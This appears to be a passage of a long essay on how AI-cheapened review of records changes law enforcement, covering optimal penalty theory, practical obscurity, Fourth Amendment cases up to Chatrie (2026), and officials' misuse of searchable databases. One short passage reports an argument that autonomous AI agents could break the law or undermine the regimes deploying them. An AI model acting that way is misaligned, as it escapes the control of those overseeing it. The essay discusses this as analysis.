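If the county clears 10 per cent of the dumpers it examines and fines 5 per cent of the honest builders, an expected penalty of $1,000 deters only as much as one of $850 would without these errors. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because builders gain less from being honest if they may be fined anyway.

The risk of fining innocent people does not by itself justify a lower fine. If the state doubles the fine and halves the number of people it examines, innocent people as a group lose the same amount as before. But if people are risk-averse, a small chance of a large fine is worse for them than a larger chance of a small one. This can strengthen the case for lower fines a great deal, because innocent people usually far outnumber offenders and all of them bear the risk. The case is also stronger if the harm from a false accusation grows faster than the penalty.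 A wrongful fine of $10,000 can put someone out of business, which may be far more than a hundred times as bad as a wrongful fine of $100.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) calculate what follows from this second assumption. They study organisations that screen applicants, such as a lender that can audit the income people report. Severity, Δ, is how much worse off an applicant is when caught than when accepted, so it includes the lost loan as well as any added penalty. Auditing at intensity *p* catches a cheat with probability *p* and wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability α*p*. A share *q* of applicants are honest. Auditing costs *cp*, and each wrongful flag does harm κΔ²/2, where κ is the weight society gives to such harm.

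Ebrahimi and Franceschetti hold deterrence constant, so that *p*Δ always equals some fixed amount *D*. A more severe penalty then needs less auditing, because *p* is *D*/Δ. Three costs depend on the choice:

- The cost of auditing, *cD*/Δ, falls as severity rises.
- The cost of wrongly turning away honest applicants, *qαD*/Δ, also falls, because fewer audits produce fewer mistakes.
- The harm that penalties do to honest applicants, *κqαD*Δ/2, rises with severity.

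The total is smallest when

Δ = √(2(*qα* + *c*) / (*κqα*)).

With *qα* at 0.01, κ at 0.02 and *D* at 5, the best policy changes as follows.

| Audit cost *c* | Best severity | Detection | Honest people flagged per 10,000 applicants | Total harm to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 5% | 5 | 500 |
| 0.0099 | 14.1 | 35% | 35 | 70 |
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

If auditing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the best penalty falls to about a seventh of its former severity. Even if audits are free, it falls only to a tenth, because each wrongful rejection still costs something. Ten times as many honest people are then flagged. As a group they are better off only because each accusation does one hundredth of the damage, and they would be far worse off if the lender audited more but kept the old penalty.

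The formula for the best severity does not include *D*, so when cheating becomes more tempting, the organisation should audit more and keep the penalty the same, as long as that severity stays within the permitted range.

The result depends heavily on how harm grows with the penalty. If doubling the penalty doubled the damage to an innocent person, the highest penalty would again be best at any audit cost. Nobody has measured κ, and losing a loan is different from paying a fine or going to prison. The formula is best read as showing that severity should fall as auditing gets cheaper, but more slowly than the cost of auditing.

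### Certain and mild, or rare and harsh

The best moral argument for the economic view is fairness between offenders. If the county catches a tenth of dumpers and fines each one $10,000, about 5,000 builders dump their rubble and only 500 pay. If it catches all of them and charges each $1,000, the same 5,000 builders dump and each pays for his own damage. The county collects $5 million either way. Under the harsh policy, each builder who pays is in effect also covering the damage of nine others, either through bad luck or because an inspector chose to look at him.

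Becker suggested that a society might count this unequal treatment as a loss in its own right. He measured it by the standard deviation of the penalty divided by its average, which equals √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the share of offenders caught. The figure is 4.4 when the state catches 5 per cent of offenders, 3 at 10 per cent, 1 at 50 per cent and zero when it catches everyone. In a footnote he showed that including such a loss can justify more detection and a lower penalty even for offenders who dislike risk. He also pointed out that a fine compensates the rest of society for the harm if it equals the harm and is certain to be imposed. Anyone can know in advance what such a fine will be.

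States once had a reasonable excuse for punishing a few people harshly to deter others, because catching everyone would have cost too much. Where review is cheap, that excuse is weaker, and a $10,000 fine for $1,000 of damage becomes hard to defend to the person paying it.

The state can sometimes make punishment nearly certain without monitoring everyone. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance of detection, which is an expected fine of $100, and a $99 fine for people who report themselves. Nearly all offenders would choose to pay the $99, and the threat would deter almost as well. But the harsh penalty has to remain in the law, and offenders who hope to escape detection or don't know about the lower fine still risk it.

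Fairness of this kind also requires the state to monitor people evenly. If software can read only the messages of builders who advertise online, they will be penalized every time while those who work by word of mouth escape. Efficient enforcement may be uneven. Polinsky and Shavell cite earlier work showing that concentrating audits on some taxpayers, such as those whose surnames begin with certain letters, can be better than spreading them across everyone.

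### A benevolent state, gains that count and harm that is real

All these results describe what a state should do if it wants to maximise welfare and controls both detection and punishment. Real enforcement agencies have other aims. Stigler complained that they do not fully count the costs they impose on the people they investigate, including innocent people who have to defend themselves. He thought the state should in principle pay those people's expenses. He also described the US Federal Trade Commission reporting that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases in a year of checking fur and textile labels, without any standard for deciding how much inspection was worthwhile.

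Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion about private organisations. A lender that does not bear the harm of false accusations chooses the highest permitted penalty and the least auditing, even if audits become cheaper.

An agency that can raise detection but cannot change the fine may also do harm. If the county's inspectors used the cheap software to raise detection to 20 per cent and the fine stayed at $10,000, the expected penalty would be $2,000 and nobody would dump. The inspectors could report complete compliance, but welfare would fall from about $248 per builder to −$5, because every builder who faced a bill of more than $1,000 at the tip would now pay it.

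Many people would call that a success, because they see no reason to count an offender's gain as a benefit to society. Becker subtracts that gain from the harm. Stigler asked what evidence there was that society places any value on the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving such gains out would make more deterrence, and possibly complete deterrence, desirable.

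If the builders' savings are excluded, each dumped load is a loss of $1,000, and the county should deter everyone by setting the chance of being caught at 20 per cent. That is worth doing whether *k* is $2,500 or $25, so cheaper detection only reduces what the county spends. Because nobody then offends, no guilty person pays the fine, and the main reason left to lower it is that innocent people may be fined by mistake. The economic case for milder penalties is therefore strongest for conduct that is sometimes worthwhile, such as speeding to a hospital or breaking a costly regulation, and weakest for violence.

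The weakest assumption is that *h* measures real harm. The theory takes *h* as given, and a government can set it at any value. Stigler mentioned in passing that some offences are "against unjust laws". Becker's examples of severe punishment include a businessman whom South Vietnam executed for "speculative" dealings in rice, although a trader who stores rice for a shortage may do no harm.

Suppose the county has overestimated the harm, and a dumped load does $200 of damage instead of $1,000. The fine then deters some builders who would have saved more than $200 by dumping, and the savings they give up exceed the harm they prevent. When detection was expensive and the expected penalty was $500, this excess loss averaged $22.50 per builder. With cheap detection and an expected penalty of $995, it averages $158. The county applies the formula correctly in both cases, but its mistake about the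 harm causes about seven times as much loss when detection is cheap.

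## The case that high cost protected people and the law should replace it

On the obscurity view, the expense of monitoring protected people. An agency that had to pay someone for every hour of reading or watching needed a reason to choose a target, and it left most people alone because they were not worth the money. In the economic model, that expense is only a cost, so cheaper monitoring can only help a well-run state.

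Lawmakers and judges relied on the high cost of monitoring to protect people, although no law created that protection. They could let police officers watch anyone in public and let any visitor read court files because nobody could afford to watch everyone or read every file. Now that AI has made reading cheap, the same rules permit far more monitoring, and the state gains power without any new legislation.

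### A criminal record in pieces

Practical obscurity entered American law through the Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had identified the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures. The company had also allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman.

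The FBI held "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms as reported by police forces and other agencies across the country. It normally kept each sheet until the person turned 80. The FBI released what it had on three of the Medicos after they died, but refused to release its records on the fourth, Charles Medico. The journalists sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. They asked only for entries that were already matters of public record.

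The journalists argued that Medico's privacy interest in a list of public events was close to zero, and an appeals court agreed that it was minimal at best. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the journalists, although two justices agreed only with the result. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations throughout the country and a computerised summary in one place. He reasoned that if the information had been freely available, the government would not have needed to spend money compiling it and the journalists would not have needed to ask for it. State practice supported him, since only three states let the public see a person's full criminal history in that state. The other 47 restricted such summaries even though the events in them were public.

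Stevens also thought that people could regain some privacy as others forgot. In an earlier case, the Air Force Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 noticeboards, mostly without names. The Court nevertheless allowed judges to remove details that might identify a former cadet, whose offence his colleagues might have "wholly forgotten" years later. A computerised rap sheet, however, could preserve a minor arrest for decades after people had forgotten it.

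The Court weighed Medico's privacy against only the public's interest in learning how the government behaves. His arrests might have made a good news story, but they would have revealed nothing directly about the conduct of the congressman or the Pentagon. The justices therefore let the FBI withhold private citizens' rap sheets as a class, without weighing each request separately.

### Four things a searcher needs

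The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman later developed a general theory of obscurity for the internet. In their account, information online is obscure if a stranger cannot find it by searching, cannot open it without getting past a password or other barrier, cannot tell whom it concerns, or cannot understand what it means. Obscurity is a matter of degree, and it can protect people who have kept nothing secret. A woman who complains about "the usual business on Thursdays" under a pseudonym, in a forum that search engines ignore, is fairly safe even though anyone may read the post.

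Language models weaken some of these protections more than others. The agents that Lermen and colleagues tested could often identify the person behind a pseudonym for a few dollars. Models can also work out what "the usual business" means from a person's other posts. They are less useful for opening locked accounts or deciphering encrypted messages.

In 1989 the Court preserved Medico's obscurity by letting the FBI withhold its summary, which works only if outsiders cannot make their own. Where courts publish their files online, an AI agent could carry out the "diligent search" that Stevens thought impractical and assemble something close to a rap sheet, so withholding the official file would protect nobody. To restore the old obscurity, a legislature would have to restrict bulk access to the court files or limit what people may do with the results.

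### The price of following a car

The same idea has changed the constitutional law of police searches, most recently in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate, who must find probable cause and approve a specific description of what the police will search. These rules apply only if what the police do is a "search". Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case, the Court has held that police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

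Police following a car do not usually intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, because anyone on the road can see the car. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search. The defendant warned that such a ruling would let police track any citizen all day without a warrant. The Court replied that different principles might apply if technology ever made that possible.

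GPS had made long-term tracking practical by the time of *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's vehicle. The Court ruled against the police because they had physically trespassed on the vehicle, but five justices, in two separate opinions, thought the tracking had also invaded the suspect's privacy. In one of those opinions, Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that before computers, following someone for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". He wrote that people had come to expect that the police would not, and for the most part could not, record every movement of their cars.

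Alito's argument makes the cost of surveillance relevant to constitutional law. People could reasonably expect privacy on public roads partly because the police could not afford to track them. Bankston and Soltani's figures show that GPS devices removed that obstacle.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the argument to records that a company already held. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's records without a warrant. The records listed the towers his phone had connected to, an average of 101 times a day. The Court held that this was a search. It noted that a GPS device tracks one vehicle from the day an officer attaches it, whereas phone records cover everyone's past movements, so police no longer have to decide in advance whom to follow. (Schneier made the same point about stored conversations.) The Court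 left open whether obtaining less than seven days of records would also be a search.

### Two hours in Virginia

The answer came in *Chatrie*. On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could find out little else. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over records of phones that were inside a given area at a given time. Police had begun to use these warrants in large numbers.

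At the time, Google ran a service called Location History, which more than 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google first gave the police anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including movements beyond that area. They chose three of the nine and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

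The Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, repeated Alito's remark about cost and added that Location History let officers reconstruct people's movements "with no real effort". She wrote that new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government.

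The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan rejected any such free allowance, for several reasons:

- Even a short record can show that someone visited a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or an abortion clinic. The police can also choose the hours of a political rally or a gun show and see who attended.
- The Court had never made protection depend on how much the police learned. In *Katz*, they recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house.
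- The two hours came from a record of everything each user had done. Being able to select the most useful part with hindsight helped the police more than it restrained them.
- Any time limit would be hard to apply. If six hours were free, an officer might request the period from 6 a.m. to noon and then another from 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.

The Court also declined to apply the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Google had repeatedly urged people to turn on Location History and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. In Kagan's view, people do not give up their privacy just by doing ordinary things with their phones.

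The ruling left open whether the police acted unlawfully, because they had a warrant. The justices sent the case back to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether there was probable cause for each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each one precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held that the second and third steps failed, because officers chose for themselves whose records to examine more closely. The officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

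Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because courts can admit evidence from a defective warrant if officers relied on it in good faith. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, an analysis published in the week of the ruling, points out that Carpenter won his case in the Supreme Court and then lost because of this rule.

### Alito's limits and Gorsuch's diary

The majority had borrowed Alito's words about cost, but he dissented. He had always distinguished long-term tracking from short-term tracking, and he thought two hours was clearly too short to reveal all of someone's movements. The area centred on a credit union, where customers are in public view. Unlike the phone-tower records in *Carpenter*, Location History was optional, and most Google users did not use it. In his view, Chatrie had accepted the risk that Google would share his data, just as a bank's customer accepts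 that the bank may share theirs.

His hardest question for the majority was where the new rule ends. Card payments can reveal a person's politics, religion and medical history as fully as a phone's movements can, yet the police still need no warrant under the Fourth Amendment to get them from a bank. He asked whether the police would now need one for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He complained that the majority seemed to care only that the police could easily obtain location data with a technology that had not existed in "an earlier age". He also thought that legislatures should lead in regulating new methods of investigation. A supporter of the obscurity view could accept this point, since a statute can replace the protection that high cost gave as well as a court ruling can.

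Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority that there had been a search, but thought its reasoning was too vague. He asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade Chatrie's privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long without a warrant. This is a good objection to the argument from cost, because at Bankston and Soltani's rates, following one known suspect by car for two hours costs $550, which a police force can easily afford.

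The majority answers that the police did not have a known suspect. To get the same information by older methods, they would have had to follow everyone who might turn out to be near a future crime. In a town of 10,000 people, tailing every resident around the clock would cost $66 million a day. The expense of watching everyone in advance protected people in Midlothian, and it disappears even when the police look at only two hours of the results. Much the same is true of an archive of messages. A detective could always spend an afternoon reading one person's letters, but could not read the whole town's and then decide whose were interesting.

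Gorsuch preferred to ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "papers, and effects", and in the eighteenth century "effects" meant almost any personal property. Google's terms called the data "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch compared it to a diary of his travels. On this view, people still own such records when they store them with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a parking attendant.

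This approach is attractive because it does not depend on what surveillance used to cost. Peikoff (2026), in *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*, argues that judges can apply the idea of ownership to any new technology, whereas people's expectations may change with each one. But ownership protects only what people own, and nobody owns the fact that he walked past a camera. It is also doubtful that people own what a neighbour wrote about them or what an official put in their tax file. TeachPrivacy (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's blog, questions whether people have as many property rights in their data as Gorsuch assumes.

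### Equilibrium-adjustment

*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) offers a general explanation of why judges respond to technology as they did in these cases. Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor the police have any tools. Criminals have to act in person. The police can watch people in public and question witnesses, but they need probable cause to make an arrest and, ordinarily, a warrant to search a home. Kerr argues that when a new tool changes how much power these rules give the police, judges alter the rules to restore the original level. He compares judges to a driver who keeps a steady speed through mountains by pressing the accelerator uphill and easing off downhill.

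Judges tighten the rules when technology makes evidence much easier to get, as they later did in *Carpenter*, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. Kerr uses this pattern to explain why police need a warrant to search a house but not to search a car for the same evidence. The telephone also helped criminals, because conspirators who once had to travel to a meeting, where an officer might see them, could now talk from home. The Court required a warrant to listen to their calls but not to record the numbers they dialled.

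So the theory doesn't guarantee that AI will lead to stricter rules. Police can point out that when they encounter encryption in a wiretap, they now usually can't break it. A judge who wanted to restore the old balance would have to weigh that loss against what police gain from cheap AI review, and might decide that the loss is greater.

Judges also decline to restrict many tools that help police. In 1927 the Court held that shining a searchlight onto a boat was not a search, although it helped officers see cases of illegal liquor they would otherwise have missed. Kerr thinks judges adjust the rules only when a tool transforms police power. Police will argue that software which reads lawfully obtained files is like a searchlight. Their opponents will compare it to a GPS device, because the software lets a few officers do what thousands could not have done before.

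Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr as saying that equilibrium-adjustment is now the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology". He cites *Carpenter* and *Riley v. California* (2014), which required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone even though officers may search a handbag without one. *Chatrie* fits the pattern, but it is less clear that the theory could have predicted the result. Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions and is little help with the hardest questions.

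Kerr also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because a rule made too early is likely to be wrong. This is sensible advice for cars and telephones, but AI prices change within months. If judges wait for them to settle, agencies may use AI review for years under rules written for human readers. The ruling in *Chatrie* came seven years after the robbery, and by then Google had moved the records onto users' own phones.

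### What the cases leave open

*Reporters Committee* barely addresses what the state itself may do. The Court interpreted an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act and noted that whether the Constitution protects privacy was a separate question. Justice Department guidance treats the decision as a rule about which records agencies may withhold. The FBI kept Medico's file, if it had one, and could go on sharing it with police forces and prosecutors, whose work was the main reason for compiling such files. The justices also cited, without criticism, an earlier ruling of theirs that New York could keep a central computer file of everyone who obtained certain prescription drugs.

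The decision can even protect officials from scrutiny. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press criticizes its far-reaching effects on journalists. The Associated Press, for example, failed to obtain the clemency petition of John Walker Lindh, an American who had fought for the Taliban, because the government cited his privacy. The decision is still useful for its reasoning that a compilation can harm someone more than the separate facts in it. Applying that reasoning to an agency's own searches would require a new statute or a different constitutional ruling.

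*Chatrie* restricts the police only in how they acquire certain data. It did not settle whether scanning a database is itself a search.

| Material | Position after *Chatrie* |
|---|---|
| Phone location records that police demand from a company | A search, which normally requires a warrant |
| Private emails and documents stored with a company | Very likely a search, since the Court compared location records to them |
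| Bank records and lists of numbers dialled | Not a search under the third-party doctrine |
| Data that an agency buys from a broker | Undecided |
| Posts that anyone can read | Generally unprotected, because people knowingly show them to the public |
| Files that an agency already holds lawfully | Not addressed |

The last four rows include much of what an agency would want a language model to read, and some of them may change. TeachPrivacy thinks the Court has left the third-party doctrine covering very little, because people now can't avoid giving companies so much of their information, or feel that it is still theirs. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects the decision to apply to other apps that record location, such as Starbucks's ordering app, and says the doctrine's future for digital data is in serious doubt. Just Security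 calls the ruling narrow and incremental, and says it does not address whether the government may buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. The narrower reading is safer for now, because the majority did not overrule the cases on bank records and dialled numbers.

Even where the police need a warrant, that requirement replaces only part of the protection that high cost provided. Expense limited how many people the police could watch, whatever their reasons. The police must justify each warrant, but they can apply for as many as they like. TeachPrivacy cites a study of warrant applications in which judges eventually approved 98 per cent and took a median of three minutes to review each one.

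### Which balance to restore

Anyone who wants to restore an earlier level of privacy has to choose a date. In a 2001 case about thermal cameras, the Court spoke of preserving the privacy that existed when the states adopted the Fourth Amendment, in 1791. Alito's concurrence in *Jones* looked back to the years before computers, and Kerr's Year Zero is hypothetical. The choice matters for speech because most conversations between friends in 1980 left no record. By 2015, companies stored many of these conversations on their servers, though almost nobody had time to read them. Restoring the privacy of 1980 would require stopping companies from storing messages, while restoring that of 2015 would only require stopping agencies from reading them in bulk.

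People who accept roughly the same starting point still disagree about the result. In *Fourth Amendment Law by Analogy*, a review of Kerr's recent book, Tokson (2026) reports that Kerr would leave geofence data, purchased data and licence plate records outside the Fourth Amendment. The *Chatrie* majority invoked the same history of costly surveillance and protected geofence data. Alito, who had described that history first, would not have protected it. Tokson concludes that equilibrium-adjustment is an intuitive judgement about how much police power seems reasonable, with little theory to guide it. In *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr’s new article*, Blackman (2011) quotes a related complaint from Greenfield, a lawyer, that the balance is whatever a handful of judges perceive it to be and does not reflect any agreement in society.

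It is also unclear what a court should measure. In the invented city with unlicensed hosts, staff read 400 files and the city fined 200 people. Suppose a judge wants to restore that balance now that software can read all 8,000 files. If the judge keeps the number of files read constant, the software must stop after 400. If the judge keeps the number of fines constant, the software may read everything, provided investigators check only 400 of the suspects it finds. Both rules lead to 200 fines, but the second lets the city read the messages of 7,600 more people.

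The old balance was not necessarily good either. Kerr concedes that the rules of Year Zero may have given the police too much power or too little. High cost protected people who dumped rubble in fields as well as people who had done nothing wrong, and on the economic view the state was often catching too few offenders. High cost gave the least protection to people officials were determined to watch. The US Army, for example, watched protesters intensively in the 1960s, when surveillance was still expensive.

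These objections defeat the claim that the law should return to some past level of privacy because that level was right. They are much weaker against the claim that a large increase in state power needs a decision by someone with the authority to make it. Under this second claim, the past level of privacy is only a default. An agency that wants to read every file it holds would have to persuade a legislature to allow it, explaining which offences it would look for and what would happen to everyone else's messages. The legislature, which seldom had to consider such requests when reading was expensive, might well allow a search for dumped rubble and refuse one for political meetings.

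## The case that cheap enforcement will be misused

A legislature that approves a search for dumped rubble must still give the software to officials, who may misuse it. On the misuse view, an agency pursues cases that benefit the agency itself, rather than the public as in the economic view, and high costs have so far stopped it from pursuing most of them.

### Why costly punishment restrains officials

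Friedman set out the argument in a 1999 article, *Why Not Hang Them All*. He starts with a standard way of ranking punishments, by the total cost to everyone divided by the cost to the offender. A fine scores zero, because the state receives whatever the offender pays. Execution scores about one, because it takes the offender's life and costs everyone else almost nothing. Prison scores worst. Friedman (1993), in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?*, supposes that a year in prison is as bad for the prisoner as a $10,000 fine and costs the state another $10,000 to provide. The total cost is then $20,000, which gives a ratio of two.

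This ranking suggests that the state should look for punishments whose benefits offset the harm they do. Friedman illustrates the danger with a story by the science fiction writer Larry Niven, in which the state uses the organs of executed criminals for transplants. The organs make up for the lost life, and the criminal is no worse off than under an ordinary execution. But everyone who might need a transplant has a reason to support the death penalty for more crimes, and by the end of the story it applies to dangerous driving.

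Friedman once proposed that offenders who could not pay a fine should work it off. His opponent in the discussion replied that when colonial governments in Africa wanted a road, they found an excuse to convict some local people and sentenced them to build it.

Officials can punish too much even when they don't profit from it. In *A Different Argument Against the Death Penalty*, Friedman points out that the people who order an execution bear very little of the burden. Benevolent rulers could be trusted with such a punishment, but ordinary ones will make bad decisions when the burden falls on someone else. A prison sentence takes money from the state's budget every year, which gives officials a reason to ask whether it is worthwhile. Americans who oppose the death penalty have, in effect, restored that restraint by making executions slow and expensive.

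### A driver with $50,000

Friedman's modern example is civil forfeiture, which lets American police seize property used in a crime. The legal case is against the property, so the police need not convict the owner or even suspect him. To recover the property, the owner has to show in court that it was probably not used in a crime.

He imagines a driver carrying $50,000 in cash for a down payment on a house. A police officer far from the driver's home stops him, searches the car and decides that the money must come from drugs. The driver may contest the seizure in the officer's town, but the police will then charge him with drug dealing, and he will have two cases to win. If he gives up the money, they will let him go.

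Friedman says that this is "not, unfortunately, a wholly fictional story". It illustrates the incentive, though not how often police behave this way. The seizure costs the department little and brings in $50,000, while the driver has to pay to find out whether it was justified.

### From cheap punishment to cheap detection

Friedman's 1999 argument is about punishment, so applying it to detection is an inference, though one he has partly made himself. In a footnote to the 1993 article, he counts among the drawbacks of enforcement the risk that governments will put powers meant for catching criminals to worse uses. In *Law Enforcement × 2* (2008), he adds that technology that makes laws easier to enforce also makes bad laws easier to enforce. He says a government can be stopped from doing something bad by making it illegal or by making it impossible. Reading everyone's records used to be so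 expensive that some abuses were nearly impossible.

Suppose a city department keeps the money from a $100 fine for a paperwork offence, and one file in 50 reveals a violation. Each file then brings in $2 on average. If a clerk who earns $40 an hour takes half an hour to read a file, each review costs $20, so the department loses $18 per file and doesn't look for violations. If software reads a file for one cent, the department gains $1.99 per file, before the cost of collecting the fines. On these figures, the department would make the same choice even if the offence did no harm.

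Paying the fines into a general fund would remove the department's profit, but the search would remain cheap, so a department head who wanted impressive figures or disliked a certain group of residents could still order one.

This argument is weaker where punishment is still expensive. Cheap AI review doesn't make trials or imprisonment cheaper, so an agency that has to pay for both still has a reason to choose its cases carefully. The argument is strongest for fines, seizures and withdrawn licences. It also applies to officials who want the information for themselves, such as an officer who is stalking someone, because they don't need an investigator, court or prison.

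### When almost everyone has broken a rule

William Stuntz (2001) argues in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* that criminal codes are a poor guide to who goes to prison, and that their main effect is to empower prosecutors, whom he calls "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers". American criminal law covers far more conduct than most people expect. It also treats the same conduct as several separate crimes, so one incident can lead to a dozen or more charges.

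A legal code can make nearly everyone an offender without being very strict. Suppose it contains 300 minor rules, and an adult has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each one in a given year. If the chances are independent, the share of adults who break at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If a city has 100,000 adults and its courts can hear 1,000 cases a year, prosecutors have to choose which 1,000 of about 95,000 offenders to charge, or about one in 95.

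When reading records was expensive, prosecutors did not know about most of these offences and could not use them against anyone. Software that reads the city's records could give them a list of names. Limited court time would still restrict the number of cases, but officials would choose whom to prosecute. In *Dilbert, Skynet and the latest from the transparency front* (2013), the science fiction writer David Brin predicts that police who can see everything but cannot arrest everyone will arrest the people they dislike.

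Governments could always afford to investigate a few enemies closely, and cheap review lets them investigate many more. Someone who writes 20,000 messages a year, at 50 tokens each, produces a million tokens. A person would need 50 hours to read them, costing $2,000, while GPT-6 Luna could read them for ten cents. Reading a year of messages from each of 10,000 donors to an opposition party would therefore cost $1,000 instead of $20 million.

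This argument also goes beyond what Stuntz wrote, and it applies only to offences that leave evidence in records. The legislature could remedy the problem without restricting the software by repealing the rules against harmless conduct. A complete list of offenders would then give prosecutors much less power over everyone else.

### How many people it takes

A government that wants to repress its opponents has traditionally needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two restraints that this places on the government. Security forces can overthrow a government that badly mistreats them or the people from whom it recruits them, or they can stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers and whole organisations can also refuse particular orders. AI weakens both restraints by doing more of the work these people do.

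*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, and it applies this argument to authoritarian practices under any kind of government.

People who do not refuse to work on a secret programme may still expose it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 78 per cent with 1,500 people, the number of plainclothes agents in the Army's programme, and 2 per cent with 20. This assumes that each person decides independently, but people often find the courage to speak when a colleague does. The real difference could be larger, because a government can find 20 loyal people more easily than 1,500.

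Software that reads messages replaces only the people who read them, however, and a government that wants to arrest 10,000 people still needs officers to do it. The argument therefore applies better to secret monitoring than to mass arrests, unless early warning lets the government manage with fewer arrests. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before protesters could exert any pressure.

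*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents could break the law or undermine the regime, and the regime could not deter them with punishments or win their loyalty. Automation could also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. A dictator therefore has reason to hesitate before giving AI agents control of important institutions. These risks matter less for a model that only sorts messages, since a government does not need its loyalty.

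### What officials have done with easy searches

Officials misused searchable databases well before language models could read the contents. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the National Security Agency to target foreigners abroad, and there were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The agency also collects the messages of Americans in contact with them. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the FBI has searched databases containing this material for information about Americans millions of times. The court that approves the programme's procedures found that the FBI's violations of the rules were "persistent and widespread". The violations included searches for people arrested during protests and for political donors.

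The millions of searches include proper ones, so the total does not show how often the FBI broke the rules. The examples matter because people who warn of misuse expect officials to look up protesters and donors. To find one of them, an FBI employee only had to enter a name or an email address. With a language model, an analyst could ask who is organising a protest without having either.

More detailed evidence comes from police use of number-plate cameras, which photograph passing vehicles and record where and when each one appeared. An officer can then search for a plate across many towns. R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity* cites a count of 122,000 of these cameras in the United States. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, collects reports of abuse. It had just over 140 examples in August 2026, according to *Public Interest Law Firm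 Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), and *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) has since grown to 279.

Many of the reports concern officers who were allegedly following partners or former partners:

- Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, obtained an indictment on 100 felony counts against an officer accused of looking up an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances over 10,000 times.
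- A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 alleged searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others.
- A police chief in Georgia tracked his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times.

In another case, a Texas deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman at her abusive partner's request after she had allegedly had an abortion.

The total of 279 includes innocent drivers whom police stopped because a camera misread a plate, and a company that kept data for too long. It may have grown rapidly because reporters and auditors began looking harder, and nobody knows how many officers had access without abusing it. Still, the individual cases are good evidence of what cheap searching allows, since no officer could have followed someone by car 10,000 times while also doing his job.

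Agencies also find new uses for tools they obtained for a serious purpose. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, describe how mass surveillance methods that the US government adopted against terrorism after September 2001 became routine in law enforcement, including immigration enforcement and the monitoring of protests. One early programme collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. The government confirmed it only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and an appeals court rejected its legal basis in 2015. Schneier and Cohn add that the national security agencies have never published a full cost-benefit analysis of such programmes.

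### Auditing the officials

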